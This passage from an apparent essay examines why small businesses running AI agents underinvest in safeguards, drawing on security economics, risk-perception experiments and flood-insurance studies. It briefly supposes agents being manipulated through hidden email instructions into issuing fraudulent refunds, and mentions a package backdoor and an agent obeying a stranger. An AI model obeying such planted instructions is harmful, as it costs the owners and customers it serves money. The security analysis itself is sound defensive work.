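His figures don't carry over directly to people who build agents. He was writing about consumers, whose banks usually refunded stolen money. A shop owner may get no such refund when her own agent has paid out the money using a valid key. The same test still applies, though, and some safeguards pass it while others fail. Creating a payment key that permits only refunds might take the owner twenty minutes. If her time is worth $30 an hour, that costs $10, and she recovers it within a year if the key lowers her expected annual loss from $160 to $150. Spending two minutes a day approving the agent's actions would cost $365 a year, more than twice her expected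 loss. She could reasonably skip the daily approvals, but not the refund-only key.

### What a median loss of £0 leaves out

Losses reported by British businesses seem to support Herley. In a survey of businesses by DSIT and the Home Office, the median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack in the past year was £0. For the middle half of businesses, the cost was between £0 and £200. At the 95th percentile it was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. If an owner is like the typical respondent, she is right to expect that an attack will probably cost her nothing.

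But an expected loss is an average, which can be large even when the median is zero. If 95 businesses lose nothing and five lose £4,000 each, the median loss is £0 and the average is £200. In the survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, and about 5% of those, or roughly 2% of all businesses in a single year, put the cost at £4,000 or more. Those losses alone average at least £86 for every business in the country, including the ones that noticed no attack.

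The true average could be far higher. One loss of £500,000 among a thousand breaches would add £500 to the average cost, and a survey of about 2,000 businesses could easily miss a loss that rare. DSIT and the Home Office caution that high-cost cyber crimes are rare, vary widely and are hard to measure in a survey of this size.

The figures also leave out harm that the respondent never noticed or didn't bear. DSIT and the Home Office asked for the perceived cost to the organisation. A shop whose customer list had been copied could truthfully answer £0, even if its customers later lost money to fraud. The median is therefore a poor guide to whether spending is too low for society as a whole.

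These figures don't give the lamp shop's odds, because phishing was by far the most common attack in the survey and few of the businesses were probably running agents. But they do show that expected losses can be high enough to justify spending on protection even when most firms have no trouble in a given year.

### Claims that nobody can disprove

Arguments from hidden or future harm are easy to abuse because no amount of safe experience counts against them. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system is secure, since an attack may still come. To refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, someone would have to identify a system that lacks it and will never be attacked, which is impossible.

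Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. Someone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can reply that Herley has been lucky so far. So the list of recommended safeguards keeps growing with new attacks, and no evidence ever removes an item. The items also aren't ranked by importance.

This is a serious problem for anyone who tells builders that they must have a sandbox, a filter, an approval step and a log, since no evidence could disprove a claim like "Your agent isn't secure without a sandbox." It is less serious for a claim about underinvestment if the claim includes numbers and a time limit. An example is the claim that, over the next year, a sandbox will reduce a shop's losses from attacks by more than the sandbox costs. Researchers could test this by comparing similar shops with and without sandboxes, looking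 for undetected breaches in both groups.

Nobody appears to have compared, in published work, what safeguards save non-specialist builders with the money and time they take. Until someone does, the claim that safeguards are worthwhile is convincing mainly for inexpensive, one-off measures that limit large losses. Anyone who recommends safeguards that take time every day needs to show that the savings justify that time.

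### How people choose when they know the odds

Nobody can tell a real builder her true odds of being attacked, so it is hard to test whether builders would agree if they knew the facts. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, avoided this problem by simulating a bank account and setting the odds themselves. They recruited 150 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over five days, each worker could finish with up to $5 of real money. Some started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it. The others started with $1 and earned another dollar each day they logged in. A program "hacked" accounts at random, taking all the money in them.

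When participants signed up, the researchers told them that their chance of losing the money this way was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could turn on MFA, which they learned would cut that chance by 50% or 90%, but they would then have to enter a code from a text message at every login. The researchers didn't say in advance how much time this would take. They measured the time and valued it at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of what people earn on the platform.

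Turning on MFA was a good choice only if it saved a participant more than it cost. With a 1% risk and 50% protection, MFA saved an average of 2.5 cents, about what a participant earned in 18 seconds of work. With a 50% risk and 90% protection, it saved an average of $2.25. MFA was never worth the time in the lowest-risk settings and always worth it in the highest-risk ones.

Five days after the first round, the researchers invited participants to play again, with a newly assigned level of risk. The shares who chose well were:

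| Risk | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | 63% | 75% |
| All participants | 48% | 58% |

The first-round result is poor, because tossing a coin would have produced a good choice half the time. In the highest-risk settings, 37% of participants turned down protection that was clearly worth having, while in the lowest-risk settings two thirds accepted protection that wasn't worth their time. People who know the odds can therefore choose too much security as well as too little, at least when the stakes are a few dollars.

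Taken at face value, these shares mean that in the first round people turned on MFA about as often at the lowest risk as at the highest. This is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that people who saw a higher risk were more likely to turn it on. The evidence that people respond sensibly to stated risks is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

Choices improved with experience, but the reason isn't clear. Participants had learned how long the codes took, and those who had been slow to log in were slightly less likely to choose MFA the second time. People tended to repeat their first choice whatever their new odds, and this habit was by far the best predictor of what they chose. Some of the improvement may also be due to dropouts, since 125 people finished the first round and only 107 finished the second. Fewer than ten of those who returned had been hacked or had lost money,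 too few to show how such experiences affect later choices.

The participants were younger and better educated than the American public, and a builder with $8,000 at stake might think harder than someone with $5 at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that a builder who hears the true odds may not act on them.

Redmiles and colleagues also estimated what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered MFA to its workers, using hypothetical hacking rates of 20% a year for a quarter of them and 1% for the rest. If everyone used it, every thousand workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to save $148. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend $32 to save $128. Builders' stakes differ at least as much. Someone whose agent drafts advertisements can sensibly skip safeguards that would be well worthwhile for someone whose agent issues refunds.

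## Learning from a record without attacks

Builders rarely know the odds of an attack, so they may judge the risk from their own history. The lamp shop's agent has answered email for months, and as far as the owner can tell, nothing has gone wrong. A decision from experience is a choice based on outcomes a person has experienced rather than on stated probabilities. When losses are rare, most people experience fewer of them than the odds would suggest, so such decisions can leave them with too little protection.

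### What 24 quiet months can rule out

Suppose the shop faces a 1% chance of an attack each month (another invented figure), and that one month's luck doesn't affect the next. That is about 11% a year, well above the rates in the earlier example. About 79% of owners in this position (0.99 to the power 24) would see no attack in two years, and they would still face the same 1% chance the month after. At that rate, the $200 package of safeguards would save the owner about $680 a year of her own money if it again removed three quarters of the risk.

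She can conclude little from two quiet years. If the monthly chance of an attack is p, the chance of 24 quiet months is (1 − p)^24. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of p if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^24 equal to 0.05 gives a p of 11.7%, so she can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a monthly chance that high. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a year is more than three in four.

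She also can't use her own record to decide whether to buy the package. In the earlier example, it was worth its price to her if the yearly chance of an attack was above about 3.3%. She would need about 90 years without an attack to show, with the same confidence, that her risk was lower than that. Two years without an attack have a 96% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 2% and a 90% chance if it is 5%, so they barely help her distinguish between those risks. Ninety similar shops could collect the same evidence in one year if attacks on them were independent and every owner noticed any attack.

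### Attacks that nobody notices

Owners probably don't notice every attack. If the lamp shop's owner notices only one in five, a 1% monthly chance of an attack becomes a 0.2% chance of an attack she knows about. About 95% of owners would then notice no attacks in two years. Roughly 17 in every 100 owners would have had an attack and believe they hadn't. The lamp shop's owner can also rule out much less, because after 24 months without a noticed attack, the true monthly chance could still be almost 59%.

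An owner can see from her accounts that a lamp was priced too low, but not that someone copied her customer list. A month with no sign of an attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that an attack would have produced signs she'd notice. If she never reads the logs and has no other way to find out about a theft, such a month is no evidence of safety. Reading the logs helps her catch attacks, and it also makes a month in which she finds nothing some evidence that she is safe.

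*When to Reset Your Keys* treats this as a problem of timing, in which a defender must decide how often to replace keys or apply patches without knowing when stealthy attacks will occur. The analysis builds on FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of something and can't immediately see who has it. It compares methods of learning from incomplete feedback with the best fixed schedule. A small shop could simply use a schedule, such as replacing its payment key every three months. A thief with the old key would then lose access even if the owner never noticed the theft.

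### How far a careful owner should lower her estimate

An owner who feels safer after two years without an attack may be reasoning correctly. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence, she should lower her estimate of the risk. Suppose she starts out thinking that the monthly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which puts her estimate of next month's risk at 5.5%. Twenty-four months without an attack have a 79% chance of happening if the monthly risk is 1%, but only an 8% chance if it is 10%. After those months, her belief in the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 9%, and her estimate of next month's risk to 1.8%.

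That calculation holds only if she would have noticed every attack. If she would have noticed one in five, her belief in the higher figure should fall only to 39%, and her estimate to 4.5%. If she would have noticed none, her estimate should stay at 5.5%.

Builders who relax after a period without attacks are making an error only if they relax more than their record justifies. Showing that they do takes experiments in which the researchers set the odds.

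### Reading the odds or sampling them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Israel to choose one gamble from each of three pairs, out of six in total. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities on a screen. The others saw only two buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

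| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
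| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles buying a safeguard. Most students who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who sampled outcomes took the risk. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in every pair but the second.

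In the first and fourth pairs, the students who sampled did much better than those who read the odds. Across all six results, the students who sampled gave less weight to the rarer outcome, whether it was good or bad.

Hertwig and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that people sample too little. The median student clicked about 15 times, or roughly seven per button, and a small sample tends to contain too few rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, 392 of them will see the event once or never, 285 will see it the expected two times, and 323 more often. In the experiment, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

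The other cause is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's clicks into two halves and tried to predict the final choice from each half alone. Predictions from the second half were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. Since rare events usually aren't among the latest few outcomes, recency makes them count for less even in a long record. This might affect a builder who had an attack three years ago, but it does little to explain underinvestment by a builder who has never noticed one, because the early part of her record looks the same as the recent part.

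Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between reading the odds and sampling outcomes. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description - Experience gap*, tested four explanations in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, attitudes to unknown odds, the form in which people receive the odds, and imperfect memory. When they compared choices directly, only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. After correcting for this and fitting a model of people's preferences, they found that sampled rare events had too much influence on choices, not too little, though there were signs of a smaller gap from other causes. They also note that the gap's size varies widely between studies and that some studies have found the reverse.

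This dispute affects what would help builders. If poor samples are the whole explanation, the lamp shop's owner may be reasoning soundly from too little information, and incident figures from many similar shops could help her. But if people also discount a danger they know about, better figures may not change what they do.

### When people know about the danger

In the first experiment of *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), 24 students chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always took away 3 points. The other had a 15% chance of taking away 20 points and otherwise took nothing, so the average loss was the same. After each choice, the screen showed what both buttons had produced. Every student therefore saw every loss, so missing information can't explain the results. From round 51 onwards, the students also estimated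 the chance that the risky button would cause a loss in the next round.

On average, the students estimated the chance of a loss at 27%, though they had seen losses about 16% of the time up to then. Yet they pressed the risky button 80% of the time. Anyone who believed the 27% should have expected to lose 5.4 points a round on the risky button, nearly twice as many as on the safe one. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of a loss and chose as if it were smaller than it was. A second experiment with 40 students and different payoffs gave a similar result.

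Right after a loss, students thought another loss was less likely (18%, compared with 28% after a round without one). But over the whole experiment, they also pressed the risky button less often right after a loss (56%, compared with 77%). Barron and Yechiam report a similar pattern in a field study of reactions to suicide bombings, where people thought the risk had gone down right after an attack but behaved more cautiously. They attribute the high estimates partly to availability, the ease with which examples of an event come to mind, and the choices to people's reliance on a few recent outcomes.

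If builders are like these students, asking them how likely an attack is may reveal little about what they will do. An owner could give a worryingly high figure and still run her agent as if the figure were close to zero. But the students did not completely ignore their estimates. Those who thought a loss more likely tended to avoid the risky button. Choosing that button wasn't in itself a mistake, because the two buttons cost the same on average, but it was odd that students chose it while believing it was the worse deal.

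Many builders have been warned about attacks but have never seen one. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether it matters if the warning comes before or after the safe experience. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning about the $15 loss before they started. Others read it after 50 rounds, with a note that the danger had been there all along. In the second experiment, everyone saw the results of both buttons, and the analysis left out the few people who saw the large loss, so by round 51 all the remaining participants had the same information.

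Under Bayes' rule, the timing of the warning shouldn't have affected choices in the last 50 rounds, but people who had read it at the start chose the risky button 53% of the time in those rounds, and people who had read it halfway through chose it 80% of the time. In a third experiment, nobody found out about a large loss until the end, much as a builder might learn of a theft long afterwards. There, people chose the risky button 46% of the time after the early warning and 71% after the later one. Barron and colleagues attributed most of the difference to people giving more weight to an early warning, and a smaller part to their tendency to keep pressing the same button.

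The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents a round, so the participants who kept pressing it weren't choosing badly. But the experiment shows that the same warning has less effect on people who have already run the risk without harm. Barron and colleagues found hints of this outside the laboratory. After American regulators put a strong warning on the stomach drug cisapride, use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. Those groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they needed the drug.

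### Paying to prevent a security failure

*The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a builder's situation. Participants ran a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten trials each. A "security failure" would lose them 100 points, and they could remove this risk by updating the system. For some participants, an update always deducted 10 points. For others, it deducted 10 points at first but might later deduct none.

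Giving up 10 points to avoid a loss of 100 is worthwhile if the chance of that loss while the protection lasts is above 10%. If the protection lasts ten trials, a risk of just over 1% per trial is enough. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues set the odds so that the best strategy was to update at the first opportunity, even when a free update might come later. Waiting might save 10 points, but it leaves the person unprotected in the meantime.

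When the price of updating varied, people were less likely to update and did worse, for two reasons. Participants who had been through periods with free updates were slower to learn that they should update at once. Many also behaved as if they intended to wait for a cheap update and then forgot to install it. The lamp shop's owner could easily do the same if she put off restricting her payment key until the next quiet afternoon, because nothing would remind her when it came.

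People who had experience with the system before choosing also updated less. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues included an experiment in which people made a one-off decision about a risk, and conclude that people should choose a default policy for updates before they gain experience with the system. This fits the result on early warnings. For an agent, it would mean that on the day the owner connects her accounts, she sets the refund cap and the limits on what the agent can look up, before uneventful weeks make them look unnecessary.

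Experience could also correct a mistake. Participants who knew that automatic updates existed made fewer updates by hand, presumably because they relied on the automatic ones, but this effect disappeared as they gained experience. Using a system can evidently teach people some things about its protection, but it doesn't reliably teach them the value of preventing a rare loss.

*Update now or later* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2020) reports a similar result from a simulated workplace. Participants could install a security update immediately at a high cost or wait until it was free. Attacks were unlikely but did great damage, and updating immediately was again the best choice. Participants learned with experience to delay, but the cost of the update and their general willingness to take risks also predicted how much they delayed.

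Participants in both experiments played for points and had a button that was certain to work. A builder has to find a safeguard, set it up and hope it covers the right attack. But she also stands to lose more than points, which may make her more careful. The experiments support the idea that a record without attacks can discourage people from using worthwhile protection, but they can't show how many builders go without safeguards for this reason.

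### Near misses

Some builders have had their own warning, an attack that failed by luck. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by chance did not (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015). An owner had a near miss if their server would have installed the LiteLLM backdoor had it updated during the three hours when the bad versions were available. So did the developer in China whose animated character meowed on a stranger's orders, if the character also had access to anything worth stealing.

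A near miss ought to make an owner more worried. In the example with monthly risks of 1% and 10%, 24 quiet months lowered her belief in the higher figure from 50% to 9%. If one of those months had instead brought an attack that failed by luck, her belief should have ended at about 53%, slightly higher than where it started.

Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the statistical risk hasn't changed. In studies of floods and hurricanes summarised by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions if they had been through a near miss.

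How people react to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. They relax if they think "nothing happened" but tend to become more careful if they think "that almost happened." Evidence from computer security is mixed. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013) describes two experiments in which participants imagined making security decisions after different past experiences. A near miss made them more likely to choose the safer response when the options were described as gains. When the options were described as losses, participants were most cautious after recalling an attack that had destroyed data, less cautious after recalling a near miss, and least cautious after recalling a false alarm.

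False alarms may be a particular problem for agents. If a filter keeps flagging honest customers' emails, an email that does contain hidden instructions will look to the owner like another false alarm. What she learns from a failed attack also depends on why it failed. If the refund cap stopped it, she learns that the cap works, but if the attacker mistyped an address, she learns only that attackers are trying.

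### Drifting away from the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people in an organisation get so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer see it as breaking them, although outsiders do. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) applies the idea to computer security, starting from a business jet that crashed on take-off in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored checklists and warning signs. Each time people skip a check and nothing happens, skipping it the next time seems more normal.

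The security researcher Johann Rehberger extended the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on the blog Embrace The Red in December 2025. He describes how companies gradually come to rely too much on the output of language models, especially in agents. They let that output trigger actions with real consequences, it usually goes well, and they start to drop human oversight. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of serious economic harm.

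By May 2026 Willison had noticed the habit in his own work. He has 25 years of experience as a software engineer and used to draw a firm line between vibe coding and professional programming with AI. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admits he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, even for software other people will use. The agents kept getting straightforward tasks right, and he worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

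Some of that trust is reasonable, since hundreds of correct results are good evidence that the automation will handle the next ordinary task correctly. But like the tests of the lamp shop's agent on real complaints, those results provide little evidence about how it would handle an attack.

Vaughan's idea fits professional teams better than it fits the owner of the lamp shop. Willison had a rule about reviewing code and drifted away from it, but the shop owner stopped watching her agent after a week and never had a rule to break. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators look for broken rules after a disaster but rarely study organisations that broke similar rules without one. We therefore can't tell from accident reports alone how dangerous the drift was.

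Years without a disaster should also affect the views of people who warn of one. According to *AI state of the union*, a set of notes on a podcast interview, Willison had predicted three years running that AI would have a "Challenger disaster", named after the space shuttle lost in 1986. By Bayes' rule, each year without one should have lowered his estimate of the risk. Those years should have had less effect on his view of small thefts, because these don't make headlines and the victims may never discover them.

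### When the past is a poor guide

All the calculations so far assume that the risk stays the same from month to month. Attackers make that unlikely. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) point out that attackers learn to strike when people least expect it. Attackers also focus on places with more targets. A builder who ran an agent through 2025 without trouble did so when fewer people had agents to attack, so her record is weak evidence about a year in which criminals can send the same malicious email to thousands of agents. The risk could also fall, for example if new models become harder to trick, and then an old record would make agents look more dangerous than they are.

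The owner changes the risk whenever she gives the agent something new to do. Suppose the agent only drafted replies for 20 months, and she then connected it to the payment account. After 24 months without an attack, she has only four months of evidence about fraudulent refunds. At 95% confidence, those four months can't rule out a monthly chance of a fraudulent refund as high as about 53%.

People don't always underrate the risk of an attack. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* reports an online experiment with 4,800 participants in four countries, who often bought more insurance and security than was economically best for them. Many people using the simulated bank accounts of Redmiles and colleagues also accepted protection that wasn't worth their time. These results are consistent with the laboratory studies of experience if the participants were mainly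 reacting to risks they had read about. They suggest that a builder may start out too cautious. If so, a few months without attacks could bring her closer to the right amount of protection before leading her to use too little.

No experiment described here followed people who build agents. The nine developers in China put off security until their product grew or they faced a concrete threat, which fits this account, but they might have done the same because security work takes time. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following builders from the day they switch on an agent. If ignorance is the main problem, builders would add safeguards as they learn more. If quiet months discourage them, safeguards would become less common the longer an agent runs without a noticed attack. Builders who are just tired of approving every action would switch off the approvals but leave a refund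 cap in place, since a cap takes no effort to keep.

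## Judging risk by the incidents that come to mind

A builder who has never noticed an attack on her own agent may judge the risk by how easily she remembers attacks on other people's. If she can't think of any, she may conclude that attacks hardly ever happen. Psychologists use the term availability for judging how common or likely something is in this way. It usually works because people remember common events more easily than rare ones, but it misleads them when an example is memorable for some other reason, such as fame or heavy news coverage.

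In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recordings of lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were swapped. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners had to say whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

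Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar errors in 1978, when they asked Americans to compare causes of death. About 80% thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. People also rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Tornadoes and accidents make the news much more often than deaths from asthma and strokes. Availability may not explain all of these errors, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess too high for rare events and too low for common ones.

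### News, personal experience and optimism

Availability differs from learning by experience because the examples that come to mind can be events a person never lived through. An owner who has gone two years without an attack has none of her own to remember, but one newspaper article can give her a vivid example.

Judging risk by the incidents that come to mind also differs from optimism bias, the belief that bad things happen mostly to other people. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones, which can't be right for the group as a whole. An individual may still be right. If a few reckless shops carry most of the risk of an attack, most owners are safer than average.

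Suppose the lamp shop's owner, after two years without a noticed attack, reads about a candle shop whose agent paid $6,000 in false refunds. The three explanations predict different reactions:

| What guides her | Her estimate for similar shops | Her estimate for her own shop | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own record | Little change | Little change | Nothing |
| Examples that come to mind | Rises | Rises | Restricts the payment key |
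| Optimism about herself | Rises | Little change | Nothing |

If availability explains her reaction, she should also worry less as she forgets the story. An owner who meant to restrict the key but hadn't done so by spring might never do it.

### Buying insurance after a flood

The best field evidence on how people react to rare disasters comes from flood insurance in the United States. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which doesn't go up after a home floods. Which towns flood in a given year depends on the weather, so homeowners in flooded towns and those elsewhere shouldn't differ much in how careful they are.

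Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. He counted a community as flooded if the government paid a claim there for damage to public property. He controlled for lasting differences between communities and for statewide changes in each year.

Before a flood, purchases of flood insurance showed no trend. In the year of the flood they were 8% higher than the year before, and a year later they were 9% higher. They then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. These increases are relative, so in a town where 20 of every 100 homes had insurance, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 22. Most uninsured homeowners therefore stayed uninsured even after a flood.

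Insurance purchases also rose by about 3% in unflooded communities that shared a local television market with a flooded area, a third of the increase in flooded communities. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Television markets can be very large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles), so Gallagher could separate the effect of news from the effect of living nearby. Among unflooded communities in the same market, distance from the flood made no difference to the increase in purchases.

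These homeowners apparently didn't consider whether the news was relevant to them. If two counties have usually flooded in the same years, a flood in one should be better evidence of the risk in the other than a flood somewhere with a different history. But purchases rose no more when the flooded area included the county with the most similar record. Availability predicts this result, since a distant flood on the evening news is as easy to remember as a relevant one. The result also counts against the ideas that people learn only from their own losses or always assume disasters happen to someone else.

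### Forgetting, moving and learning

A flood is evidence about the risk of floods, so a rise in purchases after one doesn't prove that people are reasoning badly. The size of the rise and the speed of the later decline are harder to justify. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, and a homeowner estimates the yearly risk by dividing floods by years, which gives 10%. If the town floods again the next year, her estimate rises to 6/51, or 11.8%, and five dry years then bring it down to 10.7%.

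A second homeowner also starts at 10%, but she gives each year a fifth less weight than the year after it. Her record therefore counts as only about five years of evidence (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5), however long the town's history. The same flood raises her estimate to 28%, and five dry years bring it down to about 9%. Gallagher tested both kinds of model against the insurance data. The equal-weight model predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline, and a model that discounted older floods always fit best.

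Discounting could mean that people forget earlier floods, or that they move away and newcomers know nothing about them. The evidence on moving is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many new arrivals didn't react more strongly to a flood. Gallagher concludes that the data are consistent with availability and with several kinds of learning from incomplete information. The flood studies show that recent and publicised disasters change behaviour, but they don't establish the mental process behind the change.

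### People who don't insure before a disaster

The economist Howard Kunreuther began studying in the 1970s why people at risk go without insurance. For a study published in 1978, he and his colleagues interviewed about 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California. The government heavily subsidised flood premiums, but many of the uninsured knew little about the available insurance or had never considered the hazard a serious problem. People who had been through a disaster, or who knew someone with a policy, were more likely to buy insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a later paper he co-wrote, notes that relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States buy flood insurance voluntarily.

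Going without insurance can be sensible if it is poor value. Gallagher points out that most homeowners paid 30–40% more than the government's own estimate of their expected damage. But *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* found that in high-risk flood zones fewer than 60% of homeowners bought insurance, even though premiums were only two thirds of what those homeowners cost to insure. *Flood Underinsurance* (2024) estimates that 70% of uninsured households would benefit from buying it. It also found that underinsurance correlated strongly with households' beliefs about climate risk, which suggests that at least some of them had misjudged the danger.

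How easily people recall disasters can't fully explain why so few buy protection, even where disasters are vivid, because price matters too. After the government began to charge premiums closer to each home's actual risk, the number of insurance policies that homeowners chose not to renew rose from 31,000 to 84,000 a year, according to EconoFact.

Homeowners can also take precautions that last after their worry fades. Using data on Facebook friendships, Rickard found that people bought more flood insurance, and more of them raised their houses above flood level, after floods hit places where they had friends. A raised house remains protected even if the owner later lets the insurance lapse. The lamp shop's owner has a similar choice in the week after she reads about the candle shop. She could start approving every refund by hand, which she will probably give up once the story fades, or she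 could set a refund cap, which would stay in place after she stops thinking about the risk.

### What victims do after a cyber attack

In the UK government survey by DSIT and the Home Office, 61% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack said they had acted since the most disruptive one to prevent another. The figure was 83% where that attack had a material outcome, such as the loss of money or files. About a fifth of the attacks had such an outcome, so roughly 56% of the other businesses must have acted.

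Businesses also responded differently when a breach or attack had a material outcome. Among all businesses with a breach or attack, 31% changed staff training or communication and 29% made technical changes, such as updating antivirus software. Among those with a material outcome, technical changes were the most common response, at 41%, but 14% did nothing.

Many of the businesses that did nothing may have had good reason. Most of the disruptive attacks were phishing, and a business that receives a fake invoice and deletes it has little to repair. The survey recorded only whether businesses had acted, so a single email reminding staff to be careful could count. It also has no figure for how many businesses without a breach updated their antivirus software or trained their staff over the same period, so we can't tell how many of the 61% acted because of the attacks.

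For *How I Learned to be Secure*, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek surveyed 526 people in the United States in 2016, whose ages, incomes and other characteristics roughly matched the census. They asked about passwords, antivirus software, updates and MFA, and 28% of respondents said they had adopted at least one protective habit because of a bad experience or a story about one. They counted the two together, so the survey can't show how many people learned from their own experience and how many from someone else's.

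Of 225 people who had rejected advice about antivirus software, updates or MFA, more said that following it was inconvenient (28%) or that it contained too much marketing (17%) than that they hadn't had a bad experience (13%). For antivirus software, 15% also said they didn't need it because they were careful, which sounds more like optimism bias. People may not know what influences them, but if these answers are accurate, only a minority rejected the advice because they hadn't had a bad experience.

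### Careful people notice more attacks

Surveys that compare victims with non-victims can't easily show that attacks make people more careful, because people who take security seriously are more likely to notice an attack. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (de Bruin, 2022), a dissertation that uses a 2019 European survey, names earlier experience of incidents among the factors that influence secure behaviour, but the influence could run the other way.

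An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 90 of 100 careful owners use MFA, as do 30 of 100 careless ones. Attackers hit 20 owners in each group, and 16 of the careful victims notice, compared with four of the careless ones. If MFA users are as likely as the others in their group to be attacked and to notice, 78% of owners who report an attack in a survey will use MFA, compared with 58% of those who report none. Being attacked will seem to have made owners more careful, even though none of them changed their behavior.

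Surveys give some reason to think that people and businesses with more technical skill notice more security incidents. Redmiles and colleagues found that people with better internet skills were more likely to have learned from a bad experience, and suggested that they may be better at recognising such experiences and working out the cause. In the UK survey, 63% of information and communication businesses identified a breach or attack, compared with 43% of all businesses. These businesses were also more likely to have a board member responsible for security (51% against 31%). Attackers may target them more, but they probably also detect more of the attempts.

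A comparison of businesses with and without a breach also needs to account for size, because otherwise some of the effect of a bigger budget would be attributed to the breach. Large businesses, which have more staff and money, were much more likely to identify a breach. Of those that had one, 84% acted afterwards, compared with 58% of the smallest businesses.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If attackers mostly succeed against people with poor protection, victims will start out less protected than everyone else, and may look no better protected than average even after they improve. Researchers can avoid both problems by following the same people before and after an attack and comparing them with similar people who weren't attacked. Gallagher could do this for floods because rivers flood homes regardless of how carefully people manage them.

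### Publicity and action

Large cyber attacks on British retailers were prominent in the news when DSIT and the Home Office ran their survey in late 2025. In follow-up interviews, organisations of every type and size brought up such attacks unprompted. Several said their boards had become more interested in security. A person at one large company said its board now wanted to take less risk because of a growing run of "catastrophic stories" rather than any single event.

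Other interviewees doubted that the concern had led to much. One, at a small professional firm, said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure." The survey figures are mixed too. The share of businesses that trained staff in security stayed at 19%, and the share that called security a high priority didn't change significantly. Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had carried out a risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%. But among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share that required MFA rose from 35% to 43%.

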